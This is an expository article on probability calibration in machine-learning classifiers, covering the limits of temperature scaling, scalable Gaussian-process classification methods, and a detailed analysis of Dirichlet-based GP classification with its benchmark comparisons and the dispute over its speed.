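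In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to pooled data from ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 75 combinations of corruption type and severity alongside the clean images. The predictions were well calibrated on the pooled data but often much worse calibrated on single corruptions. Their method fits a separate temperature for each group, then trains a linear regression to predict the right temperature from the network's internal features. Each new input gets its own temperature, and the user doesn't need to know its group. On microscope images of cells from several laboratory experiments, the average ECE per experiment was 0.262 for an uncorrected ResNet, 0.098 with one temperature and 0.029 with predicted temperatures. The method also helped on experiments absent from the calibration set, though less.

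Temperature scaling can produce misleading confidences when the labels hide disagreement among annotators. Many datasets record only the majority vote. If six out of ten people see a wolf in a photograph and four see a dog, the label is "wolf", and fitting a temperature to such labels pushes confidence towards 1 if the model predicts the majorities correctly. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with a correction fitted to the full distribution of human answers. The temperatures fitted to majority labels did worse in all nine configurations, by between 0.002 and 0.134 in Brier score, and the gaps were larger for language than for images. Isotonic regression had the same problem, so the labels are a more likely cause than the restriction to a single parameter. Whether a confidence near 1 is wrong depends on its use, since it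 may forecast the majority vote well but the next person's answer badly.

### Why one temperature cannot detect unfamiliar inputs

A more basic limit is that temperature scaling cannot separately correct overconfidence on inputs unlike anything in the training data. It acts only on the logits, so two inputs with the same logits get the same probabilities. If a clear photograph of a cat and a patch of random noise both produce (4, 1, 0), both get 0.74 for "cat" at T = 2. The calibration set contains no information about the noise, and even if it did, raising T to lower the confidence on the noise would also lower it on the photograph.

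*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, produce arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input moves away in a fixed direction, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between its top two logits usually grows in proportion to distance. If the gap is 3r at distance r, a temperature of 2 reduces it to 1.5r, and the top probability still approaches 1. Not all classifiers have this fault, since the same paper shows that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular points, give almost uniform probabilities far away. The theorem describes the limit of great distance, but pixel values have a fixed range, so it does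 not determine how confident a network will be on a particular strange photograph.

Temperature can still help separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones when their logits differ. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses temperatures as high as 1,000 to do this. At that temperature, ranking inputs by top probability is almost the same as ranking them by how far the largest logit exceeds the average of the others, and this gap tends to be larger for familiar images. But the probabilities become useless. Logits of (4, 1, 0), for example, give a top probability of 0.334, barely above one third. The temperature that best separates inputs is therefore very different from the one that best calibrates the probabilities, and no temperature can separate two inputs with identical logits.

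Yu and colleagues predict the temperature from internal features, so two inputs with the same logits can get different temperatures. But they fit their regression on familiar groups, and nothing forces the predicted temperature to rise as an input moves away from those groups.

Temperature scaling produces a single probability vector for each input, even when calibration is perfect. A prediction of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) may concern an input that resembles thousands of training examples split evenly among three classes, or one that resembles none of them. A Dirichlet distribution can distinguish these cases, as Dir(100,100,100) and Dir(1,1,1), but a temperature-scaled softmax output cannot. Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration and isotonic regression also turn one vector into another, so they have the same limit however much calibration data the user collects.

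## Why is Gaussian-process classification expensive?

A Gaussian process gives each logit a variance as well as a mean, and the variance grows with distance from the training data. Two inputs with the same mean logits can therefore receive different probabilities, which temperature scaling cannot achieve. However, Gaussian processes require a lot of computation. Even for regression, the exact formulas use a matrix with one row and one column per training example. Classification has no exact formulas, and the classic approximations repeat the slowest matrix step many times.

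### Regression and its cubic cost

In regression, the training data are N measured values y₁, …, y_N, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let C be the N × N matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and c the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. For a GP with prior mean zero, the function's value at x is then Gaussian, as Williams, Tetali and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification*, write out:

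mean = cᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹c.

The earlier example has one training point, so these formulas reduce to simple arithmetic. An exact measurement of 2 at input A gave the value at B a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19. If the measurement has a noise variance of 0.25, the mean falls to 0.9 × 2/1.25 = 1.44 and the variance rises to 1 − 0.81/1.25 ≈ 0.35. The measured values affect the mean but not the variance, which depends on where the training inputs lie.

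Software usually handles the inverse by factorising C + σ²I into a triangular matrix and its transpose. This takes about N³/3 operations and memory proportional to N², so doubling the number of examples requires eight times as many operations. One of the datasets in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) had 262,144 training images. Its matrix would take up 550 GB, but the study's graphics processor had 80 GB of memory. With enough memory, a machine that performs ten trillion operations per second would need about ten minutes for one factorisation.

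Training usually requires more than one factorisation because the kernel's parameters must also be chosen. The most important is the length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be while their function values remain strongly correlated. Analysts usually choose these parameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training data, and each new setting requires another factorisation.

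### Why class labels break the formulas

A GP classifier has one unknown function per class, called a latent function because nobody observes its values. The softmax turns the values at an input into class probabilities. With two classes, a single latent function f is enough, and the probability of the first class is sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). By Bayes' rule, the posterior distribution of the latent values is proportional to

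(Gaussian prior) × p(y₁ | f₁) × … × p(y_N | f_N).

In regression, each likelihood factor p(yᵢ | fᵢ) is Gaussian in fᵢ, so multiplying these factors by the Gaussian prior gives another Gaussian. The prior and likelihood are then called conjugate. In classification, each factor is a sigmoid or softmax instead. The label "spam" is evidence that f is positive but gives little information about its size, so the factor levels off for large f and the posterior is skewed. Normalising the posterior requires an integral over all the latent values at once, which has no closed form.

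The last step, prediction, is easier. The classifier averages the sigmoid over the distribution of f at the new input:

p(class 1 | x) = ∫ sigmoid(f) p(f | data) df.

This integral is one-dimensional, and a computer can evaluate it quickly if p(f | data) is Gaussian. The standard methods therefore replace the true posterior with a Gaussian.

### Three Gaussian approximations

Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, put these methods into a common form. The variance at a new input becomes

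k(x, x) − cᵀ(C + W⁻¹)⁻¹c,

which is the regression formula with W⁻¹ in place of σ²I. The diagonal matrix W holds the strength of the evidence from each label. In regression the noise variance stays fixed while the algorithm computes the posterior. In classification W depends on the latent values that the algorithm is trying to find, so it has to guess W, factorise, improve the guess and factorise again. Ten classes, ten rounds and a hundred kernel settings would mean 10,000 factorisations. At ten minutes each, that is about ten weeks.

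The methods differ in how they choose the Gaussian:

- The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior and matches the curvature there. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, used it for problems with any number of classes.
- Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each label's factor with a Gaussian one. It takes one factor out, puts the true factor back, computes the resulting mean and variance, and adjusts the Gaussian factor to match them. It cycles through the labels until nothing changes.
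- Variational inference searches for the Gaussian q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the true posterior. This is equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The divergence heavily penalizes a q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so q tends to be too narrow.

A single training point shows the differences. Suppose its label is positive and its latent value has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 25.

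| Method | Mean of f | Standard deviation of f | Average probability of the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| Laplace | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Expectation propagation | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| Variational inference | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.85 |

The posterior has a long right tail, so its mean lies well above its peak. The Laplace approximation centers its Gaussian at the peak, which makes its mean too low. With only one label, expectation propagation (EP) matches the posterior's mean and variance exactly. Variational inference gives the correct average probability in this case, although its distribution is slightly too narrow.

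Nickisch and Rasmussen found the same order in an example with two training points. The divergence from the exact posterior was 0.118 for EP, 0.161 for variational inference and 0.557 for Laplace. EP's result was as good as any Gaussian can achieve, while an older variational method with a looser bound reached 3.546. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, had already found EP better than Laplace and surprisingly close to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior itself. Nickisch and Rasmussen recommend EP in nearly all cases unless very little computing time is available, but the computing time for all these methods scales with N³.

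### Inducing points and small batches

With inducing points, the model keeps the function's values u at only M chosen inputs and uses the regression formulas to extend them to all other inputs. The largest matrix to factorise is then M × M instead of N × N, where M might be a few hundred. For regression, this reduces the computation in a training step from order N³ to order NM², but each step still uses the whole dataset.

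Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014), in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*, removed this last dependence on N. They give u a Gaussian distribution q(u) with a free mean and covariance, and maximize

Σₙ E[log p(yₙ | fₙ)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)).

The first term is higher when the latent values explain the labels better. The second is the divergence of q(u) from the prior and does not involve the data. Because the first term is a sum over examples, a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, as in neural network training. With two classes, each expectation is a one-dimensional integral. A step with a batch of B examples takes on the order of M³ + BM² operations. For M = 200 and B = 1,000, this is about 48 million, regardless of dataset size. Training also adjusts the kernel parameters and moves the inducing points to where they are most useful, often near the boundary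 between classes.

Hensman and colleagues trained such a stochastic variational GP to separate odd from even handwritten digits, using 60,000 training images, 200 inducing points and batches of ten. It reached 97.8% accuracy and a log loss of 0.069. They also predicted flight delays from records of 5.9 million US flights. A linear classifier had an error rate of 37% and a log loss of 0.642 on held-out flights, and the GP outperformed it within a few minutes. *RAVEN* (2025), a system for validating planets around other stars, still uses this method.

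GP classification is therefore not always slow, as a NIPS reviewer of *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (2018), the paper that introduced GPD, pointed out. EP and Laplace must repeatedly factorise a huge matrix, but a variational GP can train on small batches, while GPD, as implemented in that paper, used the full dataset at each step. Timings by Williams and colleagues support the reviewer's objection. On a two-class physics dataset with 120,064 training examples, a variational GP trained in 46 seconds and GPD in 5,587.

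The remaining computation comes from the M³ term, the number of steps and the number of classes. With more than two classes, the softmax couples the latent functions, so the one-dimensional integrals become multidimensional and the software usually estimates them by sampling. On a dataset with 11 classes and 48,509 training examples, the variational GP took 492 seconds, over ten times as long as on the larger two-class problem.

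### Adding variables to recover closed formulas

One way to avoid the difficult integrals is to add random variables that make the problem conjugate again. Galy-Fajou, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate*, first replace the softmax with a "logistic-softmax":

pₖ = sigmoid(fₖ) / Σⱼ sigmoid(fⱼ).

They then introduce three sets of variables. The first removes the denominator through the identity 1/z = ∫₀^∞ exp(−λz) dλ, which turns the sum into a product with one factor per class. The second set has Poisson distributions and turns each factor into a sum of powers of sigmoid(−fⱼ). The third has Pólya–Gamma distributions and turns each power into a mixture of terms that are Gaussian in f. Given all the added variables, the posterior of the latent functions is exactly Gaussian.

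Training alternates between updating the added variables and updating the latent functions, with a closed formula for each. Each step takes on the order of KM³ operations for K classes, or M³ if it uses only a sample of the classes. On five datasets with up to 581,000 examples, training was about ten times faster than for a variational GP with a "robust-max" likelihood, and 10 to 100 times faster than a scalable version of EP. Robust-max depends almost entirely on which latent function is largest, so its probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, and it was badly calibrated when classes overlapped.

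Galy-Fajou and colleagues found the logistic-softmax about as well calibrated as the softmax on artificial data with three classes. In 2026, Williams and colleagues got much worse results on a 26-class dataset of letters. The logistic-softmax had an accuracy of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.48, compared with 0.96 and 0.04 for an ordinary variational GP. At that accuracy, overconfidence could contribute at most 0.24 to the ECE, so the model must have been strongly underconfident.

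A possible reason is that a sigmoid cannot exceed 1, so a large latent value for one class isn't enough for high confidence. If the other 25 latent values stay at their prior mean of zero, each adds 0.5 to the formula's denominator, and the top probability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 12.5), or about 0.07. With a softmax, the top probability could approach 1 in the same case. Differences in software and tuning may also have contributed.

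Two-class problems avoid this limit because the ordinary sigmoid needs only the Pólya–Gamma variables. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026) splits a multi-class problem into a tree of two-class decisions and fits a GP with inducing points and Pólya–Gamma variables at each branch.

### When averaging moderates confidence

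Averaging the sigmoid over an uncertain f pulls the probability towards one half. If f has mean 2 and no variance, the probability is 0.88. With a variance of 4 it falls to 0.77, and with a variance of 25 to 0.65. The probability falls because the sigmoid flattens out above 2, so raising f adds less to the probability than lowering f by the same amount takes away. The averaging acts like a separate temperature for each input, set by the GP's uncertainty there. With two classes and a Gaussian f, the averaging never changes the predicted class.

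This protection depends on the kernel. In one common kernel, the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. If the nearest training input is 3 units away and its latent value is known exactly, ℓ = 1 gives a correlation of 0.01 and leaves the variance at almost its full prior value. With ℓ = 10, the correlation is 0.96 and the variance falls to 9% of the prior value, so the classifier is almost as certain as at the training input. A very short length scale causes the opposite problem, because every new input then has almost no correlation with the data and gets a probability near one half. A very small prior variance of f also keeps all probabilities near one half, while a very large one makes the sigmoid act like a hard step.

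Zheng and colleagues tested different length scales on 50,000 microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some with breast-cancer metastases. Raising the length scale from 49, about the median distance between images, to 200 left accuracy at 92.3% but worsened calibration, increasing the ECE from 0.050 to 0.072.

A poor approximation of the posterior can also leave predictions overconfident, because averaging over a posterior whose variance is too small moderates the probabilities too little. Hensman and colleagues also tested a variational method that treats the latent values as independent, and it was often overconfident. On several datasets, a few confident errors made its log loss too large to report.

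Zheng and colleagues avoid the Gaussian approximation by sampling. They approximate the kernel matrix as LLᵀ, where L has only 200 columns, without storing the full matrix. The latent values are then L times a vector of 200 independent standard normal variables. They draw 1,000 samples of that vector with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method. The factorisation took 16 seconds and the sampling about 20 minutes, compared with about five minutes in total for a stochastic variational GP. Both GPs worked on features from a pretrained image network, and the times exclude computing these features. Their method handled about 300,000 training points, compared with 10,000 for a 2025 MCMC method they cite.

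Zheng and colleagues trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth. The sampled GP had an ECE of 0.021, and the variational GP had an ECE of 0.173. The variational GP missed 30% of the tumour images, while the sampled GP missed 3%. The narrow variational posterior cannot fully explain the missed tumours, because too small a variance cannot move a two-class prediction across the 50% threshold. The latent means must have differed as well. The two models also used different inducing points and kernel parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling. The variational GP ranked tumour images above healthy ones slightly more reliably, in 99.4% of pairs against 99.2%. Its main fault was giving tumour images too low a probability of being tumours, which a correction fitted to labelled images from the new hospital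 might largely fix.

### Regression on 0/1 labels

A much faster shortcut is to treat classification as regression. For each class, the analyst codes the labels as 1 for that class and 0 for the others, then applies the regression formulas directly. If all classes share the same kernel and noise variance, one factorisation is enough for all of them, because only the vector y changes from class to class.

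As with the Brier score, the expected squared error is lowest when the output equals the true class probability q. Least-squares regression on 0/1 class labels therefore recovers the true class probabilities, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible function.

With limited data, nothing keeps the outputs between 0 and 1. Suppose a GP with a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01 is trained on two inputs, 0 with label 0 and 1 with label 1. Its output is 1.06 at input 1.5 and −0.32 at input −0.5. Far from both training inputs, the output returns to the prior mean of 0, which would mean that class 1 is impossible there. Subtracting the average label before fitting avoids this last problem, but the outputs at 1.5 and −0.5 still fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

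The noise model is also wrong. Regression assumes the same noise variance everywhere, but the variance of a 0/1 label is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and almost zero when the class is nearly certain. The GP's variance does not depend on the labels, so it is the same whether an input's neighbours all have label 1 or are evenly split.

In *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018) compared GP regression on the class labels with proper GP classification. On artificial data with known class probabilities, regression approached the true probabilities more slowly. On real two-class datasets, it tended to be underconfident, with an S-shaped reliability curve and outputs too close to 0.5. Platt scaling largely corrected this, and its sigmoid also keeps every output between 0 and 1. But it needs separate labelled examples,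 so Milios and colleagues had to hold back 20% of the training data to fit it.

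## How does the Dirichlet-based Gaussian process turn classification into regression?

Regression on 0/1 labels has exact formulas, but its outputs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and its noise model is wrong. *On Approximate Inference for Generalized Gaussian Process Models* (2013) proves that this regression results from applying a Taylor approximation to the proper GP classification model. Dirichlet-based GP classification (GPD) keeps the regression formulas but uses a better approximation. It replaces each label with a real-valued target and a noise variance, both derived from a Dirichlet distribution. A final softmax keeps the predictions between 0 and 1.

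### The label as a Dirichlet observation

Milios and colleagues first use each label to infer a distribution over the class probabilities at its input. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution with the same small parameter a for every class. The label raises the observed class's parameter to 1 + a and leaves the others at a. With three classes, a = 0.01 and a label of class 1, the result is Dir(1.01, 0.01, 0.01), which has a mean of about (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

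The parameter a must be positive because the Dirichlet distribution is undefined when any of its parameters is zero. It also determines how strongly a single label affects the class probabilities. With K classes, the mean probability of the observed class is (1 + a)/(1 + Ka). For a = 0.01, this is 0.99 with two classes, 0.80 with 26 and only 0.505 with 100, so problems with many classes usually need a smaller a.

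A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Milios and colleagues listed four earlier papers, from 2013 to 2016, that combined Dirichlet distributions with Gaussian processes. The reviewer saw novelty in splitting the Dirichlet distribution into independent Gamma variables and in approximating each of these with a log-normal variable.

### From Gamma variables to regression targets

The entries of a Dirichlet vector depend on each other because they sum to one. To get around this, draw an independent positive number xᵢ for each class from a Gamma distribution with shape αᵢ and rate 1, then divide by the sum:

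πᵢ = xᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ.

The vector π then exactly follows the Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁, …, α_K. Each class now has its own variable, which a separate Gaussian process can model.

A GP needs Gaussian observations, and a Gamma variable is not Gaussian. Its logarithm is not Gaussian either, but GPD treats it as if it were. In other words, it replaces the Gamma variable with a log-normal one, whose logarithm is Gaussian by definition. If that logarithm has mean m and variance s, the log-normal variable has mean exp(m + s/2) and variance (exp(s) − 1) × exp(2m + s). A Gamma variable with shape α and rate 1 has mean α and variance α. Setting the means and variances equal gives

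exp(m + s/2) = α and (exp(s) − 1) × α² = α,

and solving for s and m gives

s = log(1 + 1/α) and m = log α − s/2.

The regression target is m, and the noise variance is s. The pair (m, s) takes one value for the observed class (α = 1 + a) and another for all the other classes (α = a).

| a | Target, observed class | Noise variance, observed class | Target, other classes | Noise variance, other classes |
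|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.65 | −3.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | −0.33 | 0.69 | −6.91 | 4.62 |
| 0.001 | −0.35 | 0.69 | −10.36 | 6.91 |

GPD then fits one GP regression per class to all the training examples. The formulas are those of ordinary GP regression, except that a diagonal matrix of the noise variances replaces σ²I. GPD computes its Gaussian approximation to each label's likelihood once, before training, whereas EP, Laplace and variational inference must search for a good one.

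This makes the method easy to add to regression software. *Exact GP Regression on Classification Labels*, a tutorial for the widely used GP library GPyTorch, implements GPD as a fixed-noise regression model that transforms the labels automatically. *Multiclass Classification with Dirichlet Distributions* builds on the same component in Vanguard, a GP library from the British intelligence agency GCHQ. *Improved Random Features for Dot Product Kernels* (2022) uses GPD to apply a fast approximation of GP regression to classification.

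Exact GPD takes more computation than regression on 0/1 labels when there are many classes. Label regression needs one factorisation for all classes, but the noise matrix in GPD differs between classes, so a 26-class problem needs 26 factorisations for each kernel setting.

### A prediction worked through

Suppose there are two classes and one training example, which belongs to class 1. Let a = 0.01, and let both latent functions have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 4. At the training input, the regression formulas multiply each target by 4/(4 + s), where s is its noise variance:

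- For class 1, the mean is −0.33 × 4/4.69 = −0.29 and the variance is 0.59.
- For class 2, the mean is −6.91 × 4/8.62 = −3.21 and the variance is 2.14.

GPD draws many pairs of latent values from the two Gaussians, applies a softmax to each pair and averages the results, which gives class 1 a probability of about 0.89. Applying the softmax to just the two means would ignore the posterior variance and give 0.95. As in other GP classifiers, averaging over uncertain latent values makes the prediction less confident.

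Far from the training example, both latent functions return to a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The average probability there is 0.5, but about 44% of individual draws give one of the classes a probability above 0.9. GPD therefore represents ignorance by a wide spread of possible probability vectors, much as Dir(1,1,1) does. With K classes, the average probability far from the data is 1/K for each class, however rare some classes are in the training set. Keeping the predicted probabilities of rare classes low there requires giving each latent function its own prior mean.

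An ordinary two-class GP classifier needs only one latent function, because a second would be its negative. In GPD, a label of class 1 gives one function a target of −0.33 with a noise variance of 0.69, and the other a target of −6.91 with a noise variance of 4.62. The targets are not negatives of each other and the noise variances differ, so GPD needs two functions even for two classes. Subtracting one target from the other would leave a single function with targets of 6.58 and −6.58 and the same noise variance, 5.30, for every label. That would be label regression followed by a sigmoid, which loses the difference in noise between the two functions.

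### What the unequal noise does

The difference in noise matters where classes overlap. Suppose very many training examples share the same input, and 90% of them belong to class 1. The posterior variance there shrinks almost to zero, and each latent function approaches the average of its targets, with each target weighted by one over its noise variance.

For class 2, 10% of the targets are −0.33 with a weight of 1.45 each, and 90% are −6.91 with a weight of 0.22 each. The rare positive labels therefore get much more than 10% of the total weight, and the function settles at −4.10. The function for class 1 settles at −0.44, so class 1 gets a probability of 0.975. With equal noise for all labels, it would be 0.995. The correct probability is 0.9, so the unequal noise removes only some of the overconfidence.

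The remaining error depends on a. The next table gives the probability of class 1 in the same limiting case for other values of a and other true frequencies.

| True frequency of class 1 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 | a = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| 0.90 | 0.902 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| 0.99 | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

With a = 0.1, GPD is almost perfectly calibrated at a frequency of 0.9 but underconfident at 0.99. Its probability for class 1 cannot exceed 0.964, even if all the labels agree. With a = 0.001, it is overconfident throughout. No single value of a gives calibrated probabilities at every frequency, and more data do not remove the error if a stays fixed. The error arises because each label has only two possible noise variances, which the same NeurIPS reviewer called somewhat limiting.

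Experiments agree with this calculation. Williams and colleagues trained GPD on artificial data with three classes and gradually increased the overlap between them. Values of *a* close to zero worked well when the classes were far apart. Larger values worked better when the classes were mixed, and kept GPD's predictions accurate and well calibrated.

### Choosing a

Maximizing the marginal likelihood is the usual way to choose kernel parameters, but it does not work for choosing a, because changing a also changes the regression targets. A larger a pulls the targets closer to zero, which makes them easier for a GP with a prior mean of zero to fit, whether or not the predictions improve.

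In the example with a single training point, lowering a from 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.001 raises the probability of the observed class from 0.81 to 0.89 and 0.92, but lowers the log marginal likelihood of the two targets from −4.5 to −6.5 and −8.7. Maximizing the marginal likelihood would therefore select 0.1, the value with the worst prediction. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of using the marginal likelihood to fit kernels. The marginal likelihood is higher when a model explains the data it was given, but it doesn't indicate when the kernel is a poor choice.

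A smaller a also has less effect than the distance between the targets suggests. As a falls, the target for an unobserved class drops towards minus infinity, but its noise variance grows too. For small a, the target is about −1.5 times the noise variance. A single label therefore cannot lower a latent mean below −1.5 times the prior variance, which is −6 in the example.

Milios and colleagues propose fitting the model with several values of a and keeping the value that gives the lowest log loss on the training labels. On four datasets, the curves of training and test log loss were lowest at the same value of a. They selected 0.1 for one of their nine datasets, 0.01 for five and 0.001 for the three with more than two classes. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that performance was quite sensitive to a and asked for the curves of the other five datasets.

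Training log loss is a risky criterion when a flexible kernel can fit every training label, because it tends to favour high confidence. Williams and colleagues instead minimised the average of log loss and ECE on a validation set. Like Milios and colleagues, they chose 0.01 for two datasets and 0.001 for a third, but they chose 0.1 rather than 0.01 for two datasets with overlapping classes. Both criteria require a separate fit for each candidate value, so searching over four values takes about four times as long as training once.

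### Where the log-normal approximation is poor

Milios and colleagues acknowledge that a log-normal variable does not accurately approximate a Gamma variable with a small shape parameter. The shape parameter is small for every unobserved class, so the inaccuracy affects most of the targets.

A Gamma distribution with a shape of 0.01 and its log-normal approximation have the same mean and variance but differ greatly on a logarithmic scale. The Gamma variable has a median below 10⁻³⁰, compared with 0.001 for the log-normal. Its logarithm has a mean of about −101 and a standard deviation of about 100, compared with −6.9 and 2.1 for the log-normal. The differences are much smaller for the observed class, which has a shape of 1.01. The logarithm of that Gamma variable has a mean of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with −0.33 and 0.83 for the log-normal.

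Matching the mean and variance of the logarithms instead would give an unobserved class a target of −101 with a noise variance of about 10,000, so a label would barely change that class's latent mean. In the one-point example, it would lower the latent mean of class 2 from 0 to −0.04 instead of −3.21.

The approximation is less harmful than it looks from these figures, because the softmax turns both 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³ into probabilities near zero. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) plots the distribution of the observed class's probability in a two-class problem. The Gaussian version follows the original Dirichlet closely and is slightly smoother.

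Williams and colleagues found a case where the approximation causes errors. Predictions can use samples of either the latent functions or the noisy targets, which are the latent values plus label noise. On three well-separated classes with a = 0.01, a single draw per test input gave an error rate of zero with latent values but 7.6% with noisy targets. The errors occur because the log-normal variable has a heavy tail, so a wrong class sometimes gets the largest score. The problem grows with the number of classes and shrinks as a falls. Averaging over many draws reduces it, and sampling the latent functions, as Milios and colleagues do, avoids it.

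The spread of the sampled probabilities may also be unreliable. In reliability diagrams for four two-class datasets, Milios and colleagues found that GPD's predictive distribution was narrower than that of a variational GP, although both were well calibrated on average. They left the difference for future work. Part of the explanation may be that the fixed noise variances are too small where classes overlap. If 100 labels at one input are evenly split between two classes, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 0.20 under a logistic likelihood but about 0.15 under GPD with a = 0.01. If so, a user who treats this spread as epistemic uncertainty would underestimate that uncertainty, and the ECE would not reveal the error.

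### The experiments of 2018

Milios and colleagues compared four methods on nine datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of test problems. The training sets ranged from 10,980 examples (EEG recordings) to 4 million (SUSY, a particle-physics dataset). Six problems had two classes, and the others had 5, 11 and 26. The four methods were:

- GPD, with inducing points,
- the stochastic variational GP of Hensman and colleagues, but trained on the full dataset at every step,
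- GP regression on the 0/1 labels, corrected by Platt scaling,
- Nyström kernel ridge regression, a non-probabilistic relative of GP regression that uses a subset of the training points, also corrected by Platt scaling.

Each method used between 200 and 500 inducing or subsampled points, depending on the dataset. GPD and the variational GP trained on all the training data, while the other two methods had to hold some back for Platt scaling. Results are averages over ten random splits into training and test data, or five for the two largest datasets.

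The variational GP usually beat label regression. GPD tended to fall between the two, but did best on some datasets. It was well calibrated without later correction, which was the main aim. One NeurIPS reviewer found GPD competitive but not obviously superior, and thought it hard to argue that it dominated label regression with Platt scaling. GPD's main advantage over that simpler method is that it needs no held-out data.

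The largest differences were in training time. The published version reports them for three datasets, with the variational GP using the smallest number of inducing points tested.

| Dataset | Variational GP | GPD, same inducing points | Ratio | GPD, most inducing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LETTER (26 classes) | about 14,000 s | 201 s (500 points) | 70 | 1,550 s (1,600 points) |
| MINIBOO (2 classes) | about 10,000 s | 847 s (400 points) | 12 | 4,244 s (800 points) |
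| MOCAP (5 classes) | about 16,000 s | 256 s (500 points) | 63 | 2,175 s (1,600 points) |

GPD's error rate fell as the number of inducing points grew. Even with the most inducing points, GPD trained faster than the variational GP did with the fewest, so a user could use the saved time for a finer approximation.

GPD is faster because it has fewer parameters to optimise. With Gaussian noise, a formula gives the best distribution of the values at the inducing points. Without such a formula, a variational GP has to learn a mean and a covariance matrix for each class. For LETTER with 500 inducing points, that is about 126,000 numbers per class and 3.3 million in total. In GPD, the optimiser adjusts only the kernel parameters, which all classes share, and any inducing points that are free to move.

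### The dispute over the speed-up

The NeurIPS reviewer mentioned in the previous section doubted that this comparison was fair. In theory, a step on the full dataset takes about the same amount of computation for both methods, because they factorise matrices of the same size. The variational GP needs more steps, but small batches make each step fast, and it loses this advantage when each step uses the full dataset. The reviewer also complained that the submission did not make clear whether "speed-up" referred to training or prediction.

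Milios and colleagues replied that their claim about repeated matrix factorisations concerned training time and applied to standard implementations of EP and the Laplace approximation. The reviewer was not satisfied, because the experiments included neither method, but still voted to accept the paper. They suggested focusing on cases where the method has a clear advantage, such as active learning, in which a program repeatedly chooses new examples to label and can reuse the kernel parameters between rounds.

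The published version addresses some of this criticism by acknowledging that small batches make the variational GP much more efficient. Its supplement reports that GPD still converged faster on most datasets. In the public code, *Dirichlet-based GP Classification* by Milios, Camoriano and colleagues, the main experiments time the training of the full-data variational GP until the optimiser detects convergence. A separate set of runs tracks log loss over time for GPD, the full-data variational GP, and variational GPs with batches of 200 and 1,000. The ratios of 12 to 70 therefore measure GPD's advantage over full-data training, and its advantage over training in batches is smaller.

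In 2026, Williams and colleagues repeated seven of the nine comparisons with different software and trained the variational GP in small batches. GPD was slower on all seven datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GPD | Accuracy, variational GP | Log loss, GPD | Log loss, variational GP | Time, GPD | Time, variational GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 108 s | 29 s |
| HTRU2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 92 s | 26 s |
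| MAGIC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 126 s | 29 s |
| MINIBOO | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 5,587 s | 46 s |
| LETTER | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 4,443 s | 697 s |
| DRIVE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 16,839 s | 492 s |
| MOCAP | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 5,497 s | 154 s |

The variational GP was between 3.6 and 122 times faster than GPD. Batches explain only part of the difference, because GPD also took longer than it had in 2018. On MINIBOO with 400 inducing points, its training time was 847 seconds in the 2018 study and 5,587 seconds in the later one. Software, hardware, optimiser settings and stopping rules can evidently change which method is faster.

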